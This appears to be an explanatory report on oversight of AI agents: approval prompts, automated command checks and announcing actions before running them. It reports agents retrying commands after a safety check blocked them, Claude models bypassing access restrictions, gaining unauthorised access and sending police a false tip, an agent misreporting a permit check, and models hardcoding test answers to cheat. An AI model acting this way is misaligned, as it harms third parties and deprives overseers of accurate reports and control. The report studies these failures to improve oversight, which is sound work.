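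OpenAI tests the system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic. When it released Astra, the company also began monitoring all outside use in which the model can call tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that this takes significant computing power. The company is considering more use of internal activity and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. A confession is a message to a supervisor, so it may have some of the same weaknesses as an announcement.

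A monitor that raises an alarm after a command has run can limit the damage but not prevent the error. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, therefore has a separate check called Auto-review. Before the agent runs certain commands outside its sandbox, a second model assesses them and can block them. After a block, the agent receives an instruction not to try anything similar. In a test that began just after such a refusal, Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra never did. A check of this kind can act before a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, while an alert to a security team would probably come too late.

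## Do people supervising AI agents stop bad actions that were announced?

People usually don't stop a bad action when the announcement is one more command to approve. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 testers one dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. People object to plans much more often, and they test finished work before accepting it. But they still miss many errors, often while confident that they have checked.

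### What the supervisor sees

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code describes its work in short lines ("I'll update the login test next") and continues without waiting. It pauses only for the user to accept or reject a plan, or to approve a single command.

In March 2026, Claude Code required the user to approve every command and file change by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, the company switched most individual and small-team customers to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each command and blocks risky ones. When a command is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

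By June 2026, 62% of users had already switched off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Other companies still rely heavily on people. In a study of 86 AI agent systems in real use, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

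### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber concluded from an earlier figure of 93% that human approval was not working as a safety check (*the human in the loop illusion*).

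Neither approval rate is enough to show whether users stop bad commands. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the commands are bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 commands at random and stops only about one of the bad ones. If just two of the 1,000 commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%, and a rate of 97% would mean that the user was refusing too many. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because the agent may have started proposing fewer bad commands.

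To measure attention, researchers need to know which commands are bad. They can plant bad commands among ordinary ones and record how often people refuse the bad ones (catches) and the good ones (false alarms).

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people read the plans, which arrive less often and are written in ordinary language. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad actions either.

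### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's study did plant bad commands. Its professional testers, hired through a research firm, knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands. The table is derived from the totals the study reports.

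| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The automated check caught 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Having a tester review every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

This is close to a pure test of whether people notice the danger. The announcement showed it and the software waited for an answer, so v and s in the model from the first section were both 1. All of the loss came from n, the share of visible errors that the listener notices. American air traffic controllers did much better, catching 60% of the errors in pilots' readbacks, but they had given the correct instruction themselves a few seconds earlier.

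The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue". The automated check's block rate stayed flat throughout the session, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. However, some of the drop may come from the later group containing more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

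Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which matters because someone who refused every command would have scored 100%. As a rough comparison, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all prompts, so their false alarms cannot exceed 3% of prompts. If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless commands, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check either. Gusto, a payroll company that uses the check, found that it had blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but did not find how many of those blocks were mistaken.

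Results may differ in practice. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task should be easier to spot than a plausible error. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default.

Anthropic's figures from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

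People also catch only a small share of the errors that agents make naturally. In three experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a lead agent and several subordinate agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These low shares don't necessarily mean the person was inattentive, because another agent may have found the error first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

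### Reviewing a plan before it runs

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied reviewing plans and reviewing single actions in the same experiment. Their 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for six simulated tasks such as repaying a credit card debt or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before the assistant started, some could review each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest had to accept whatever the assistant did. Participants reviewing an action could let it proceed, comment on it or specify a different one.

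Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and errors in carrying them out, but it didn't make them better at judging whether the assistant was right. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce the correct outcome. An answer counted as well calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or execution, or distrusted a wrong one. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so a person who trusted all six would have been well calibrated half the time.

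He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people. This could easily happen when one step described two actions, because the software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action and so could lose the other. The tutorial explained this rule, but a step such as "look up the debt and pay it" sounds complete to anyone reading for its meaning.

For some tasks, involving the user also lowered the quality of the plan. When reviewers can rewrite a plan as well as reject it, making it worse is the equivalent of a false alarm. Participants who were involved found the work mentally demanding and felt less confident in their decisions.

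The choice of tasks makes it hard to tell how well people recognised flaws. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Two involved money and one a repair appointment. The three sound plans were for an alarm, a flight and a holiday. A participant who distrusted any plan involving a bank account would therefore have seemed to recognise flaws, even without noticing any.

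### When the automatic checks pass

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows this bias in a laboratory study in which 36 people used a coding agent to write six short pieces of Python code. Two pieces were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. Before they started, participants read that the checks covered only basic functionality.

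Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant said that when the tests and the automatic check both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers about how they supervise agents and heard about the same habit. One shortcut they describe is treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is right.

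But deference explains only some of the misses. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study relied on the automatic check alone in just 6 of the 71 cases. In 23, they went further but only with general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced a result that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't understand what it meant.

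In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer has to think of the right question to find an error like this, and can feel careful after doing many checks without asking it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

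Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and across the whole study an earlier obvious failure made no difference to the fix rate (39% before it, 40% after). If the short-lived effect is real, reliable agents are particularly hard to supervise, because people rarely see them fail.

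These participants reviewed finished code, and an announcement would often have given them less information. For example, "I will add up the charges and subtract the refunds" describes exactly what the customer wanted, so it would not have revealed the error in the code.

### When an explanation helps

An agent can explain the action it announces, but a fluent explanation can persuade a supervisor whether or not the action is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people work on several kinds of question with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, including the wrong ones. A related problem, which He and colleagues describe from earlier research, is the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation leaves people believing they understand a system better than they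 do.

Explanations have also reduced over-reliance in some studies, although He and colleagues note that results vary widely between settings. The effort of checking may explain much of the variation. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. An explanation could make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, depending on how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to follow. People had good reason to check the AI's route when checking took little effort and solving the maze alone took a lot.

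On this view, people who approve actions without checking them are often making a reasonable trade-off, and they will check more often if checking takes less effort. This fits Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, in which people said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the agent had been doing well. One participant in the main study said the tasks had felt unimportant, so there was no need to put in as much effort.

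An explanation such as "I will delete this volume because it is no longer needed" persuades supervisors without helping them, because they would have to investigate the volume to test it. If the agent instead lists the programs that use the volume, the supervisor can check the claim in a few seconds. However, an easy check is useful only if it addresses the actual risk. Several participants in the coding study had the agent write its own tests, which took them almost no effort but did not show them which requirements the tests had left out.

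### A record that nobody reads in time

In all these studies, a person was at the screen at the right moment to step in. Companies also run agents unwatched and keep a record to read later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the results, so they need to supervise the agents during the work. Two sets of incidents at Anthropic illustrate what happens when they don't.

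On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. The models had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

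On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one form to the Philadelphia police during a test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had reached a page about an unsolved murder, and it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions".

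Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them in October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

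Anyone who had read the text before the model submitted it would have known it was false, since a language model cannot have seen somebody in a Philadelphia street. In the formal model, v was 1 and s was 0. An announcement would have made a difference only if someone with the power to stop the language model had been reading it as the model worked.

The delay was longer in another case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

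Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude read them. A company could assign people to watch a few risky runs as they happen, but not millions. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these".

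## When is an announcement worth its cost, and what should it say?

An agent should announce an action and wait for an answer when the errors this prevents would do more harm than the delay. In practice, it should pause before actions that are irreversible or affect many people, and carry out routine ones without waiting. The announcement should name the exact target, so that software can compare it with the command even when nobody is paying attention.

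### What an announcement costs

A 40-token announcement costs a tenth of a cent, assuming a price of $25 per million tokens. Waiting for a person to answer it costs far more. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes 18 seconds to read and answer a request, each request costs $0.30, and the agent may sit idle for much longer than 18 seconds before the reviewer gets to it.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. They account separately for delaying a task, searching for an answer without help, interrupting the person and taking up the person's time with a reply. Their agents ask for missing information, not approval, but requests for approval have similar drawbacks. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it carries on. In the model, ranking each agent's question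 separately does not always give the best order, since answering one delays the others.

Frequent requests also seem to make people less careful, as they did with Anthropic's testers, so an unnecessary request can make them review a necessary one less closely.

Too few pauses can also waste time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and fix the agents' mistakes. People finished 13.5% faster when the agent stopped for confirmation at calculated points during the task than when it stopped only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier stops. With only a final check, an early error could spoil every later step. Agents in 2025 failed often, so the time saved would probably be smaller with current ones.

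### A break-even rule

Let h0 be the share of actions that do harm without announcements and h1 the share with them. If L is the average loss per harmful error and C is the cost of announcing and pausing, the requirement pays for itself when

(h0 − h1) × L > C.

In the invented example from the first section, an attentive reader reduced harm from 1.80% of actions to 1.46%, a drop of 0.34 percentage points. If each pause costs $0.30, pausing breaks even when an error costs 0.30 ÷ 0.0034, or about $88. The losses in this table are also invented.

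| Action | Loss if wrong | Average saving per pause | Worth $0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | $5 | $0.02 | No |
| Email a customer | $200 | $0.68 | Yes |
| Delete a live database | $50,000 | $170 | Yes |

The break-even loss depends heavily on the reader's attention. In this example, the reader catches 17 percentage points more of the errors than someone who gets no announcements. If constant requests reduced that gain to 5 points, the break-even loss would rise to $300. False alarms also raise it. If the gain stayed at 17 points but the reader wrongly stopped 3% of correct actions, at a cost of $2 each, every pause would cost about six cents more and the break-even loss would be about $106.

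Pausing only before irreversible actions is cheap because they are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, pausing before the 80 irreversible actions in every 10,000 would cost $24 and prevent about $272 in losses, if each irreversible error cost $1,000. Pausing before the other 9,920 would cost $2,976 and prevent about $169 in losses, at $5 per error.

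Claude estimated the 0.8% figure, often without being able to see the wider system around a tool call. The figure is also an average across very different agents. An agent that emails customers all day can undo little of what it does, so it would need a different rule.

The break-even rule assumes that the agent will act if it doesn't pause, but the agent could also decide not to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that, when the agent can decline to act, paying for an imperfect check makes sense only for a middle range of losses. Suppose an agent's belief is wrong 2% of the time, a check of it is right 90% of the time, and not acting costs $50.

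- If an error would cost less than about $320, the agent should act even if the check says the belief is wrong, so the check is pointless.
- If an error would cost more than $22,100, the agent should not act even if the check confirms the belief, because the belief would still be wrong about once in 442 cases.
- Between those figures, the result of the check can change the decision, and the check is worth having if it is cheap enough.

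For the most dangerous actions, then, a company needs a more reliable check or should not let the agent act at all.

### Where developers draw the line

Current guidance for developers follows much the same logic. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction that encourages Claude Opus 4.6 to edit files and run tests freely. Under the same instruction, the model should ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to other people, such as deleting files, overwriting shared history or sending messages.

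Anthropic is stricter about payments. For an agent that must never send payments, Anthropic recommends a tool that only prepares them for a person to release, and no tool that can move money. If an agent is meant to send payments, Anthropic recommends that a person approve each one. It also warns that written instructions guide the model but do not enforce anything.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also considers how expensive the action is, how confident the agent is that it has understood the user, and whether it has done the same thing before in that setting. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), companies that deploy agents should set intervention thresholds in proportion to the problem's severity.

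The loss per error should include everything that follows from the error. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits the corrections available later, which favours announcing before the first irreversible step. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It also treats unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault.

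Agents should not be left to decide on their own when to pause. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, with another AI model pressing them to continue. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. While preparing a building permit, one agent found records showing that a fire-safety inspection was outstanding. It wrote that it had found no blocking discrepancy, then closed the permit without the supervisor's confirmation.

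The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. Explicit warnings also made the agents safer against most kinds of risk. But the software should enforce the pause, because an agent's announcement can be wrong. In the permit case, the agent's summary was clear but false, and an approval gate would have held the action for the supervisor anyway.

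### What a useful announcement says

An announcement is most useful if it states the exact target, the expected effect, whether anyone can undo it, and what would show it to be wrong. Compare two announcements of the same deletion:

- **Vague:** "I'll clean up some old logs to free up space."
- **Precise:** "I will delete the 214 files in /srv/shop/logs/2024. This will free 3.1 GB and change nothing else. There is no backup, so it is permanent. It would be a mistake if the tax audit still needs these logs, which I have not checked."

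The vague version gives a supervisor no reason to object. Each part of the precise version can prompt a check:

| Part | What a person or program can check |
|---|---|
| Exact target | Whether the command names the same folder |
| Expected effect | Whether 214 files disappeared and everything else stayed the same |
| Whether it can be undone | Whether a backup exists, and so whether the agent should wait |
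| What would show it to be wrong | Whether the auditors still need the logs |

An announcement that doesn't name the exact target can hide a guess. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. "I will cancel your job" would have sounded right. If the agent had given the job's number and said it had picked the job by its name, the user would have had something to question.

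An announcement should also identify a file by its name and contents, because "the third file in the list" may be a different file by the time the agent acts. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a similar problem when testing 640 edits to Python files. When the contents of a file had moved by one line, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced never changed the wrong place, provided the software applied them only if it found exactly one match.

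### Can software learn anything from the stated reason?

In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that runs a shell command only after the agent declares the command's type and gives a reason. The seven types include collecting information, testing a hypothesis and making a lasting change. The harness then records which files changed and compares this with the declared type.

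The researchers gave two open-weight models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs and disclosed it in their stated reasons in 44 of those. In one run, the model announced a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The comparison with file changes caught only three runs, and the models had already disclosed the cheating in all three. One limitation was that the models were asked to state a type only for shell commands, but they did much of their cheating through a separate file-editing tool.

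A disclosure rate of 90% is impressive, but it doesn't mean a supervisor would catch 90% of cheating. The human raters looked at the reasons for actions already identified as part of the cheating. The study did not measure how often they would wrongly suspect an honest run. It also had no group of agents that acted without declarations, so it can't show whether having to declare a reason changed the agents' behaviour, or whether an ordinary transcript would have been just as revealing.

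Anthropic takes the opposite approach in Claude Code's automated check. The check receives only what the user wrote and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that its arguments cannot lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic added those messages and the tool results, the check did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions.

In an early evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

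Both approaches can be right, because they use the reason for different purposes. A candid reason helps an auditor look for cheating, but a persuasive one can win approval for a bad action. A company could use software to check the declared target and effect against the command, and it could keep the reason for later review.

### Checks that need no honesty or attention

Some errors can be detected without an announcement. Althoubi also wrote a fixed program that checks, before a shell command runs, whether the command follows the shell's grammar, names a program that exists, and uses options that program accepts.

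The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs, and four fifths of the commands were deliberately invalid. The full check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. When it gave no verdict on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many invalid commands. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. A typical check took about 2.5 milliseconds, so it would be worth running even if errors did very little harm.

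False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most commands are valid. If 200 of 10,000 commands were invalid, the full check would catch about 192 but also flag 980 valid ones. The first two checks would catch about 100 without flagging any valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail those two checks, but only warning about doubtful options.

The practical benefit may be modest, because many invalid commands would only produce an error message. Althoubi created the invalid commands artificially, and all 42 commands collected from a Claude model were valid.

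No check of this kind can detect a valid command that does the wrong thing. If the user wants to delete the 2024 logs and the agent writes a valid command to delete the 2025 logs, the command passes because the program exists, the syntax is right and the options are real. To catch the error, someone has to supply the intended target.

A declared target makes this comparison possible. For the agent in the opening example, it could work like this:

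1. The agent fills in a short form saying that it will delete the test database and nothing else.
2. The software looks up which database the identifier in the command refers to.
3. If this is the production database, the software refuses to run the command.
4. If the two match, the software runs the command and confirms that it reached the declared database.

Researchers have built most of these pieces. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called ZTAC that identifies the target before authorising an action, then checks that the action reaches it. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that estimates a tool call's effect and blocks the call if it doesn't fit a recorded intent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses ordinary code, with no language model,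 to block tools outside a plan or out of order. Software sometimes alters a command in transit, so the comparison should use the version that reaches the final program.

This comparison should catch slips but not mistaken beliefs, such as the PocketOS agent's apparent assumption that only staging used the volume it deleted.

Software can sometimes check such beliefs by looking up the facts. For example, Anthropic's automated check now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code. A similar lookup could have listed everything that used the PocketOS volume.

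### The missing experiment

Existing studies do not separate the main effects. Bobadilla and colleagues had no silent agents, Anthropic's testers saw every command in advance, and the classic experiments on pointing and calling had no group that only waited. A decisive experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and vary three things separately.

| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Text before the tool call | None, a neutral sentence, a vague announcement or a precise one |
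| Pause | None, or a wait before the action |
| Listener | Nobody, an automated check or a person |

This gives 24 combinations. When nobody is listening, the pause would be a fixed delay. Waiting gives a language model no extra computation, so a delay should not improve its accuracy. If it did, something else in the experiment would be affecting the results.

Every task would need a known correct target. Raters who did not know which condition a task came from could then classify each error as a slip, a mistake or a lapse, and separately count commands that software had altered. The researchers would also record correct actions that the listener stopped, the time each task took and how many tasks the agent completed.

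Measuring both effects together would take about 22,000 actions per condition to reliably detect a fall in harm from 1.80% to 1.46%. A person who spent 18 seconds on each action would need 110 hours to get through them. Measuring the two effects separately would take less work. To measure the speaker effect, the researchers could run agents with nobody listening and count their natural errors. About 11,000 actions per condition would be enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1.5%.

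To measure the listener effect, they could plant one error in each person's session, as Anthropic did. They would then need only about 80 people per condition to detect a rise from 10% to 27% in the share of errors caught, although differences between tasks would increase all these sample sizes. Some of the planted errors should come late in long sessions, when people are likely to be less careful.
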